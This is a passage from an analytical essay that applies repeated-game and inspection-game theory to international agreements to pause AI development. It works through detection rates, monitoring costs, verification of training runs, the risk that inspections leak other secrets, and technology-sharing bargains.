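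The open rival does not have to disclose every alarm. If it discloses a random share of them, the closed rival pays less often, so each payment must be larger. Disclosing half would require a payment of 17.8, but the closed rival would rather race than pay more than 16, so the open rival must disclose at least 56 per cent. In practice, an intelligence service would choose which alarms to disclose based on the danger to its sources rather than at random, and a closed rival that could guess which projects had the most valuable sources could cheat on those projects.

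The closed rival must also know roughly how reliable the evidence is. *Effecting Cooperation* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2009) objects that equilibria with private signals usually require each player to know how its actions affect the signals the other receives, although it never sees those signals. Secret intelligence is an extreme case, since the open rival cannot advertise the engineer's reliability without inviting a search for the engineer. If the closed rival thought the detection rate was 0.15 instead of 0.30, it would advance, because it would expect the present value of its payments to rise by only 0.8, less than the 2 it would gain.

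## Late discovery and an advance that ends the game

Even conclusive evidence may come too late to be of use. Suppose the open rival always finds out what the closed rival did, but only after a delay. The closed rival can then advance for k rounds before anyone responds. It collects 5 in each of them, and afterwards both sides race for ever. It keeps the pause if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ,

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/2. At a δ of 0.9, the threat of a permanent race outweighs the gains from six secret rounds but not from seven. At a δ of 0.99 the limit is 68 rounds.

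Patient rivals can therefore tolerate long delays in discovery, provided the race that follows hurts the cheat as much as any other race would. But a secret advance may put the closed rival so far ahead that no later race can take away its lead. Game theorists call such an outcome absorbing because play never leaves it, and threats about later rounds cannot deter the closed rival from seeking it.

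### An advance that can win outright

Suppose that a side advancing alone has a chance h of gaining a permanent lead, which is then worth W to it in every later round. If it fails, the other side responds and both race. A rival in full view keeps the pause if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ[hW + (1 − h)].

If δ is 0.9 and W is 5, the pause holds as long as h, the chance of winning, is below 44 per cent. If W is 20 instead, a 10 per cent chance is enough to break the pause, even though the other side sees everything.

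Greater patience does little to sustain the pause. A patient player will give up any one-round gain to avoid permanent punishment, but a permanent lead lasts as long as the punishment does. As δ approaches 1, the highest chance of winning at which the pause can hold approaches 2/(W − 1), which is one half if W is 5 and about 11 per cent if W is 20.

A closed rival also gets more attempts. With W at 20, a 5 per cent chance of winning would not tempt a rival in full view, but six unseen rounds would raise the chance to 26 per cent, far more than enough to tempt a closed one.

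### A race that may end in any round

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot model of the race to AGI over time. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the two countries collect interim returns from their existing AI and choose again. These returns are C each if both stay at the cautious baseline and D each if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. When AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model: A for the first country, B for the second, and a shared cost c if either accelerated.

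In the simplest version, each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives. Neither gains by switching from the baseline if

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where x is again the cautious country's chance of being first when the other accelerates. In a second version the countries watch each other and use the permanent trigger strategy. The condition for restraint, rearranged, is then

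c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is a country's loss from starting a race, which consists of the shared cost and the better interim returns it gives up until AGI is developed. The right side is its gain in the one round before the other country responds.

This example uses the earlier values that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3, c = 1) and the interim returns from the pause game (C = 3, D = 1, F = 5). If p is 0.9, the left side is 19 and the right side is 3.76, so restraint holds easily. Restraint fails once p drops below 0.46, when AGI is more likely than not to arrive in the current round. If the first country's prize were 100, restraint would fail once p dropped below about 0.77.

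The two conditions also show how much detection affects restraint. No one responds when a hidden rival accelerates, so it considers only the current round, and its condition for restraint is the same as in the version with fixed strategies. With p at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, a hidden rival holds back only if the shared cost exceeds 19.6, while a visible one would hold back even if the cost were zero.

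In the model, acceleration affects only who reaches AGI first, so restraint never postpones AGI as a real pause would. The model also keeps p constant, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing. If p fell as knowledge accumulated, both sides could foresee a round in which restraint would fail, and cooperation could unravel in the way Rasmusen warned about. When p reaches zero, the trigger condition becomes c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), the threshold of the one-shot game. Restraint can then last to the end only between countries that fear a race enough to hold back without any threat.

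### The argument that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, bases its case against any agreed pause in AI development on the prospect of an advance that ends the game. The essay takes the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) very seriously but argues that no rational state could keep to a pause.

The first premise is that the game eventually ends. Above some threshold of capability, a lead reinforces itself until the trailing side gives up. According to the essay, the folk theorem requires a positive probability that the game goes on forever, and this probability is zero unless the chance of someone reaching the threshold shrinks quickly enough over time.

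The theorem does not require that. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round. Such a game is also certain to end eventually, yet the pause holds comfortably in it under perfect observation. A footnote to the essay contains a better argument, which is that crossing the threshold, unlike a random ending, is a player's choice and benefits that player. This is the case of a permanent lead worked out above, and it defeats a pause if an attempt is likely enough to succeed and success is worth enough. Whether AI meets those conditions is an empirical question.

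Success may be worth less than the essay assumes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, lists ways the winner might fail to take all, each of which would lower W. Several actors might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or espionage, independent discovery and proliferation might prevent any of them from monopolising it.

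The second premise is that nobody can verify compliance. Nuclear weapons programmes leave traces that accumulate, but the essay describes AI research programmes that look exactly like narrow AI development or safety work until they cross the threshold. It relies on an earlier essay by the same author, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, to claim that the evidence can favour cheating over compliance only by a small, bounded factor, so observers who start from different assumptions may never agree.

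Deterrence does not require agreement of that kind. In the running example, the alarm is only six times as likely under an advance as under a pause, but it still deters the closed rival because advancing raises its risk of punishment, even if no one is certain that it advanced. If that factor were close to 1, the premise would hold, since Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit shows that almost undetectable cheating leaves almost no room for cooperation. The essay offers no measurement to support its claim that AI programmes leak almost nothing.

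Much depends on what inspectors check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a science brief, says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, but that computing power is one of the most promising things to check. A commenter on the essay proposed banning the most advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that these are easier to check than software but replied that the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, so a ceiling on computing power would fail if better methods let a state cross that threshold with less of it. The author added that computers left running for safety research could also be used to cheat, which is a problem for any pause that lets such research continue.

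The third premise concerns choice when nobody knows the probabilities. The essay uses minimax regret, a rule that picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the actual outcome and the best one available. A state that pauses may find that its rival has secretly won permanent control. The worst case for cheating is being caught and suffering sanctions or military strikes, which the essay treats as a limited loss. Cheating therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, so the rule favours it.

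The rule does not account for how likely each outcome is. If better monitoring raised the chance of catching a cheat from 1 to 99 per cent, neither worst case would change as long as cheating could still succeed. The rule is therefore a poor guide to whether monitoring can sustain a pause. The calculation also leaves out the case in which a state breaks the pause and loses control of what it builds. Its regret would then be the loss of everything it had. If that is worse than subordination to a rival, the same rule can favour pausing.

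Finally, the essay claims that uncertainty favours racing, because a state should pause only if it is almost sure that its rival will not cheat. The earlier calculation of trust supports this for a rival that nobody can ever observe. The open rival needed only 38.5 per cent trust when the payoff from being deceived was 0 per round, but it would need more than 98 per cent if that payoff were −100. With monitoring, the open rival can rely on the closed rival's reluctance to be caught, so it needs much less trust in the closed rival's character.

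### When the winner also loses

The commenter who proposed limits on chip factories and data centres also argued that AI itself might win. In the commenter's view, a state that cheats and loses control of its superintelligence is worse off than if it had complied, so it has no reason to cheat. The essay's author conceded that winning would then depend on luck, but objected that those who break a pause will be those who worry least about safety.

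Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a formal model in which the loser and the winner share the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and let the cost exceed it. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest, and if it is low, both race. At intermediate costs, the outcome may depend on trust, because each state is willing to pause only if the other does. States are most tempted to race when they are close to parity.

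Their model also has a region in which the leading state pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and does not fear catastrophe enough to give it up. If the laggard is also the closed rival, this is the worst case for one-sided monitoring, because the leader would want both sides to show restraint and would see no sign that only it was doing so.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, reduces the question to one inequality. Let U be the value of winning a race relative to keeping the agreement, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and s the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as zero. Cheating does not pay if

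U(1 − d)s < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as s is below 74 per cent. With U at 2 the limit falls to 56 per cent, and d would have to rise to about a third to restore it. If d exceeds 1 − 1/U, even certain victory does not justify cheating. (The study gives this last threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

Quick detection keeps s near one half, because the other side starts racing almost as soon as the cheat does. In a pause with one closed rival, s could be 0.5 for the open side and 0.8 for the closed one. With U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the products are 0.68 and 1.08, so only the closed side would cheat. The study acknowledges that an agreement relying on verification alone would be unstable if a cheat could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. With nearly real-time checks, the cheat would have to gain that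 advantage within hours, which the study considered not very plausible in 2025. Without such checks, a cheat might have months to gain it before anyone responded.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both run a continuing risk of a disaster that ends the game and all their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. If it is intermediate, both are. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader can reduce the danger by stopping. These results assume that each firm observes the other's progress. If capabilities instead stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes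 restraint harder to sustain.

### How much discovery is enough

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how quickly someone must discover a breach, and what that discovery is worth to the two countries. A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. They choose how much monitoring to pay for, and then each decides whether to comply or advance secretly. If one advances alone, the other may find out in time, and can then restart its own programme or keep waiting. Before monitoring costs, the payoffs are the same for both countries.

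| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

To obtain these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, which the countries split equally unless one advances unopposed. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual compliance is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and an unopposed advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dates therefore illustrate a mechanism rather than predict how long a treaty would last.

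Findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding is still useful. The chance that a secret advance escapes timely discovery is e^(−mw), so a country complies if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number the temptation, ξ, so the lowest rate of findings that deters an advance is ξ/w. With a 12-month window, that rate is 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average.

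At that rate, the chance of discovering an advance within the window is 32 per cent. This is enough to deter cheating because discovery reduces the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, while undiscovered cheating gains only 0.7 over compliance. But it gives limited protection if a country makes the attempt anyway, through misjudgement or because it values control more than Gan assumes. The attempt would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring.

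The countries would not accept that much monitoring. A rate of m findings per month costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 from an agreement, so neither accepts a rate above 0.056. Even at that rate, an attempt at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

Monitoring must therefore be intensive enough to deter a breach and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.056), and Gan finds that it later falls below that length.

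### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind the leader, but its response window is 12 months, the time it would need to catch up if the leader stood still. Its progress would slow as the gap closed, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it would have less left to learn.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the resulting capacity for research doubles every year. A secret programme begun later in the pause therefore makes the same progress faster.

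| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1. The agreement can hold until month 18.9 at the latest, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed since the first day. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breach would still be technically possible, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

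A verification standard set at the signing can therefore become useless without anyone noticing. A promise to discover any breach within a year is adequate when the window is 12 months. But if the follower cheats in month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the inspectors have kept their promise even though the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

The last possible month depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country needs to restart.

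| Monitoring cost | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As assumed | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart comes before a secret advance could succeed, so at half the cost the agreement holds for as long as the game applies. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement at the original cost would hold only until month 10.9, so a limit on new chips would make the agreement last longer. Gan also considers requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5.

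All these dates rest on the disputable assumption that being overtaken is decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow, so the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. Gan concludes that the dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it before either finished.

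### Rivals that are nearly equal

An agreement between closely matched rivals is harder to keep because neither has a large lead that would give it time to respond. If the two are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheater would need for the advance to be decisive, and measures that lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the race.

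| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from the leader's ideas | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's computing power and no help from its ideas | 4.4 | never |
| Equal rivals, six-month lead decisive | 6.0 | never |
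| Equal rivals, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

The follower with the leader's computing power needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the original follower. Halving the monitoring cost lowers the shortest acceptable window to 3.45 months, which makes an agreement with this follower possible at the start. If the leader expected to win 60 per cent of the control in an open race, the original agreement would hold only until month 2.9, because the follower would get less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat.

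### Only one side hidden

In Gan's game either country can cheat in secret. The adaptation here, which is not Gan's, has only one closed rival. The open rival's advance is visible at once, so that rival gets 1.0 by cheating instead of 2.5 and needs no paid monitoring. Only the closed rival's window matters, and findings about that rival must arrive at a rate of at least ξ/w, calculated from its own temptation and window.

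If the closed rival is the follower, and both countries still share the cost as before, the agreement's last month is still 18.9. The follower's window was already the shorter one, so making the leader transparent does not prolong the agreement. If the closed rival is the leader, the last month depends on how much progress would make its lead decisive. By the same formula as for equal rivals, it is month 12.4 if 12 months of full-speed progress would be enough, and month 22.8 if it would take 18.

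If nobody monitors the closed rival, m is zero and a secret advance is certain to succeed, giving the rival 3.2 instead of 2.5. The condition fails for any positive temptation, however long the window, because nobody will use the time to respond. This agrees with the earlier result for a rival that nobody can see.

The adaptation keeps Gan's assumption that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false and secret alarms, which Gan acknowledges could make cooperation harder. If false findings arrived once every hundred months on average, a 36-month pause would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one. If any false finding set off a race, the expected gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to about 1.05, before subtracting monitoring costs. The game also ignores discounting, which would make late discovery a weaker deterrent and bring the dates forward.

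### A threat too dangerous to carry out

Deterrence in Gan's game depends on the other country restarting after it discovers a breach. It will restart if racing is worth more to it than waiting, as it is with the original payoffs of 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race rose from 40 per cent to more than about 53 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged, racing would be worth less than waiting. The country would then do nothing after discovering a breach, and because the closed rival could predict this, no amount of monitoring would deter it.

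Greater danger can therefore protect a pause or undermine it, depending on where the danger comes from. If a lone advance carried more than a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe, instead of 20 per cent, it would be worth less than compliance and neither country would want to cheat. The LessWrong commenter had this case in mind. But if the danger comes mainly from two countries racing at once, it weakens the response to cheating and leaves the temptation to cheat unchanged.

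The problem arises in the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress. An immediate race there carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a 36-month joint pause reduces it to 2.3 per cent. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather wait than answer a breach. Its threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the window has become too short. The agreement can hold only between those two dates, so nothing in the model deters a breach in the first six months. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day. But the countries then gain less from cooperating, and they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

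## Inspection: who pays to look, and what else is revealed

In most of the cases so far, evidence about the closed rival either arrived or didn't. In practice, someone has to gather it, at a cost. In Gan's model, the countries chose at the outset how much monitoring to buy, and both paid for it. A new difficulty arises if the open rival decides in each round whether looking is worth the expense.

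### Why nobody looks at a rival that complies

Suppose the open rival can pay 1 to find out exactly what the closed rival did in a round. If it doesn't pay, it learns nothing. The closed rival can't tell whether the open rival looked. Under the permanent trigger strategy, the open rival expects the closed rival to pause, and looking would only confirm this, so it doesn't pay. The closed rival can foresee this, so it advances.

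*Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2003) shows that this happens however small the cost is. In any equilibrium where the players do not randomise, nobody looks, and everyone plays a one-round equilibrium in every round. The cost can therefore end a pause that the players could easily sustain if observation were free.

The problem largely disappears if the closed rival can see whether the open rival looked, because the two can then punish a failure to look just as they would punish an advance. Hosts can see inspectors who visit a site by agreement, but spies try to avoid being seen, so the paradox is mainly a problem for secret intelligence.

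If looking is secret, the closed rival has to give the open rival a reason to look by occasionally breaking the pause at random. What the open rival sees must also change what it wants to do next. The belief-free equilibria described earlier don't meet this second condition, because advancing is always one of a player's best replies, so a player can do equally well without ever looking. In the 2003 equilibria, a small random deviation sets off a punishment just long enough to cancel the gain from it, and the other players need to know whether the punishment has begun.

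Those equilibria work only if the cost of observation is low. In their later paper, Miyagawa and colleagues found that sufficiently patient players can cooperate at any cost of observation, because they need to observe only occasionally. Their result also requires each player's actions to have some effect, however faint, on a signal that another player receives for free.

*Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002) reaches a similar result by letting players make public announcements. In each block of rounds, the watched player secretly picks a round in which to depart from the agreed action, and the watcher secretly picks a round in which to look. When the block ends, both simultaneously announce what they did and when. If the announcements conflict, both suffer, since nobody can tell who broke the rules. In a block of 20 rounds, a watcher who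 guessed instead of looking would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of causing a conflict, as would a watched player who departed more often than the rules allowed.

Long blocks lower the cost of inspection per round, but they require patient players. In the running example, inspecting once every 20 rounds would cost only 0.05 per round. At a δ of 0.9, however, an extra advance would gain the closed rival 2 and add only about 1 to its expected losses, so the scheme would not deter the rival.

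The closed rival would also have to break the pause once in every block and admit it. Something harmless might serve the same purpose, such as a random number that the closed rival leaves inside each site. The open rival could report the number correctly only if its inspectors had gone in.

### How often to inspect

Game theorists study the choice of when to look through inspection games. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect while the other side decides whether to comply, and neither sees the other's choice. Compliance is worth zero to the inspected side. An uncaught violation gains it g, and a caught one loses it B. If inspections always catch violations and happen with probability p, a violation is worth (1 − p)g − pB. This is zero when

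p = g/(g + B).

In the running example g is 2. A closed rival that is caught still gains 2 in the current round but then loses 18 to a permanent race, so B is 16. The inspection rate that makes it indifferent between complying and cheating is 2/18, or one round in nine. This equals the lowest detection rate that worked for an alarm with no false positives. If an inspection caught a violation only half the time, the rate would have to double.

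The inspector's payoffs determine whether it will inspect this often. In the table, which lists the inspector's payoff first, an inspection lowers that payoff by 1, an uncaught violation lowers it by 20, and a caught violation lowers it by 3 in addition to the 1 for inspecting.

| | Closed rival complies | Closed rival violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −4, −16 |
| **Do not inspect** | 0, 0 | −20, 2 |

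The inspector has no reason to inspect if the closed rival is sure to comply, but the closed rival violates if there are no inspections, so in equilibrium both randomise. The inspector inspects one time in nine, and the closed rival violates one time in 17, which is just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. The inspector loses 1.18 per round on average.

In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty would let the inspector inspect less often but would not make violations rarer, because the violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate.

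The inspector can do much better by committing to its inspection rate in advance. Von Stengel explains this result, which Michael Maschler found in the 1960s, in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). The inspector announces the same rate as before, one in nine, and decides whether to inspect each time with a random device that the closed rival can check. The closed rival is still indifferent between complying and cheating, but now it complies, since the inspector could otherwise make compliance the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.18 to 0.11, and the closed rival is no worse off.

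Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir's survey *Inspection games* (2002) says that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspection, because an inspector can openly announce its plans, while a party with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will sometimes cheat. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* reaches a similar conclusion for inspections that may miss a violation. When both sides choose simultaneously, no equilibrium makes compliance certain, but an inspector that moves first can induce it.

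The announcement must be binding because once the closed rival is complying, every inspection looks like a waste of money, and a government under pressure to save will want to skip some. A treaty that requires a public draw and funds the inspectors in advance makes inspections harder to skip.

A fixed quota of inspections has a different weakness, because the inspected side can count them. In von Stengel's version with commitment, the inspected side complies while any inspections remain and violates once they have run out. Suppose a violation is possible in any month of a 12-month agreement, and the closed rival wants to violate once but would lose eight times as much if caught as it would gain by cheating. With one inspection available, there is a 55 per cent chance that it will be used up before the last month, leaving the closed rival free to cheat. With two the chance is 24 per cent,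 with three it is 8 per cent, and with seven it is less than one in 20,000. With no quota and a separate one-in-nine chance of inspection each month, there would be only 1.3 inspections a year on average, and the closed rival could never be sure that no more were coming.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The percentages above do not apply to those inspections, which were meant to help tell explosions from earthquakes. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

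### Enough to prove compliance, but not too much

Inspections were also opportunities for espionage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is expensive, and a state could let inspectors in to prove that it was not arming. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

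In their model, an agreement must therefore meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If satellites and spies reveal enough on their own, the agreement needs no inspectors. Otherwise, the inspected state has to open itself to inspection, and there may be no degree of openness that satisfies both requirements.

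In the running example, let x be the share of its sensitive sites that the closed rival opens, and suppose that inspectors detect an advance with probability 0.5x in each round and never raise a false alarm. Deterrence requires a detection rate of 0.11, so x must be at least 22 per cent. In present value, the pause is worth 30 to the open rival, and breaking it would ordinarily be worth 14. What the inspectors learn raises the value of breaking it to 14 + 40x, so the open rival keeps the agreement only if x is at most 40 per cent. Any share between 22 and 40 per cent therefore works. If the sites held more valuable secrets, so that breaking the pause was worth 14 + 100x, the maximum would fall to 16 per cent, which is below the 22 per cent needed for deterrence, and no agreement would be possible.

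Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to a permitted one, because inspectors then need more access. It is also worse when other secrets are nearby. Inspections pose little risk to a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on them. They are much more dangerous to a government that hides the state of its economy, its army and its internal divisions. A closed rival is therefore likely to need more inspection than an open one, and to have more to fear from it.

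In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect inspection would let the other state respond to arming as quickly as it could have without an agreement, so signing would not weaken it. This is less reassuring for a joint pause, because the open rival has stopped its own programme and may have to respond from further behind. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm, but they assume that little arming can succeed within a single round. If a single round offered a real chance of a permanent lead, the pause could fail even with perfect inspection.

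### Whether superintelligence is easier to control than AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence could survive this conflict. They accept the main assumption behind the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control of the superintelligence, or give a few people in the winning country enough power to end its democracy. They conclude that informed states should prefer joint restraint even to racing while their rivals hold back.

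They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then worthwhile for a state that sees at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will also hold back, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

As in the earlier calculation of trust, the low figure depends on the payoff from being deceived, which here is only 1 less than the payoff from a race. That difference seems too small if deception gives the rival a decisive military advantage. At a payoff of −50, the state would need 86 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's own example also suggests a larger loss. A state on the verge of building superintelligence sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but goes ahead because it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival would otherwise build it.

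Katzke and Futerman's case for verification draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. Control is easiest when inspectors can tell the two uses apart and when the technology is not woven into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need very large data centres and because no economy can depend on a system that nobody has built. States could also keep the computers that train frontier models apart from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

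Daley is less confident that the project can be kept separate. A large cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Several industries and an army may therefore depend on the machines that could train a superintelligence, even though no economy depends on superintelligence itself yet. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

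### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. It would reduce the risk of surprise without capping AI development. Even so, Daley argues that solving one verification problem may make another worse. AI that is better at finding hidden training runs is also better at extracting secrets from the data that inspectors collect, including data they have stored for years. An inspected state that fears this will release less data. The other state is then less certain of compliance and demands more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful.

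In the running example, better inspection tools can make an agreement impossible. Suppose new analytical tools double the chance of detecting an advance at any given level of access. The closed rival then needs to open only 11 per cent of its sites instead of 22. If the tools also double the value of what the open rival learns, the most the closed rival can safely open falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and an agreement is still possible. If they quadruple that value, the maximum falls to 10 per cent, which is less than the 11 per cent needed, and no agreement is possible. Daley has no measurements to show which case is closer to the truth for AI.

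Domestic politics can have the same effect. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban. If a legislature in the running example insisted on a detection rate of 0.25 instead of 0.11, the closed rival would have to open half its sites, more than it could safely open even with the original tools.

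Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what information leaves the site. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. The two sides could also test methods of cheating together before their negotiating positions become fixed, so that demands for more access are based on evidence.

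### Why a closed rival would open itself

A closed rival has some reason to open up without any inducement, because it earns 1 per round if it stays hidden and 3 if it opens up. It should therefore accept inspections if the secrets they expose reduce its payoff by less than 2 per round.

If inspections cost the closed rival more, the open rival could pay the difference. But paying reduces the open rival's own stake in the agreement, which makes it more dangerous for the closed rival to open its sites. A payment of 0.5 per round lowers the value of the pause to the open rival from 30 to 25, and the largest share of sites that the closed rival can safely open falls from 40 to about 27 per cent. With a payment of 1 per round, that share falls to 15 per cent, which is too little to deter cheating.

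Threats can backfire in a similar way. Sanctions or the prospect of an attack give a closed rival more reason to admit inspectors, but also more reason to fear what they will find. Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war this way. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein's government, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the disputed sites included his palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. A government that feared for its survival would have obstructed inspectors whether or not it had weapons, so the obstruction was weak evidence of weapons, though senior American officials took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

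Shared technology is another possible inducement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In each round, either side can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and rewards the side that made it. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

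Where ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it sees too little danger to make sharing worthwhile. A higher cost of losing the race can help the bargain. When they reduce that cost from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader has too little reason to keep the laggard out.

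The bargain can sometimes work even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats must pay for its own research and risks an accident that would expose it, whereas it gets the leader's discoveries for free. For some parameter values, the laggard would not cheat even if it could never be caught. This fits the earlier proof that a completely hidden rival plays its static best reply, because sharing can make restraint the best reply. For other values, the laggard gains by researching in secret, so the leader refuses to share.

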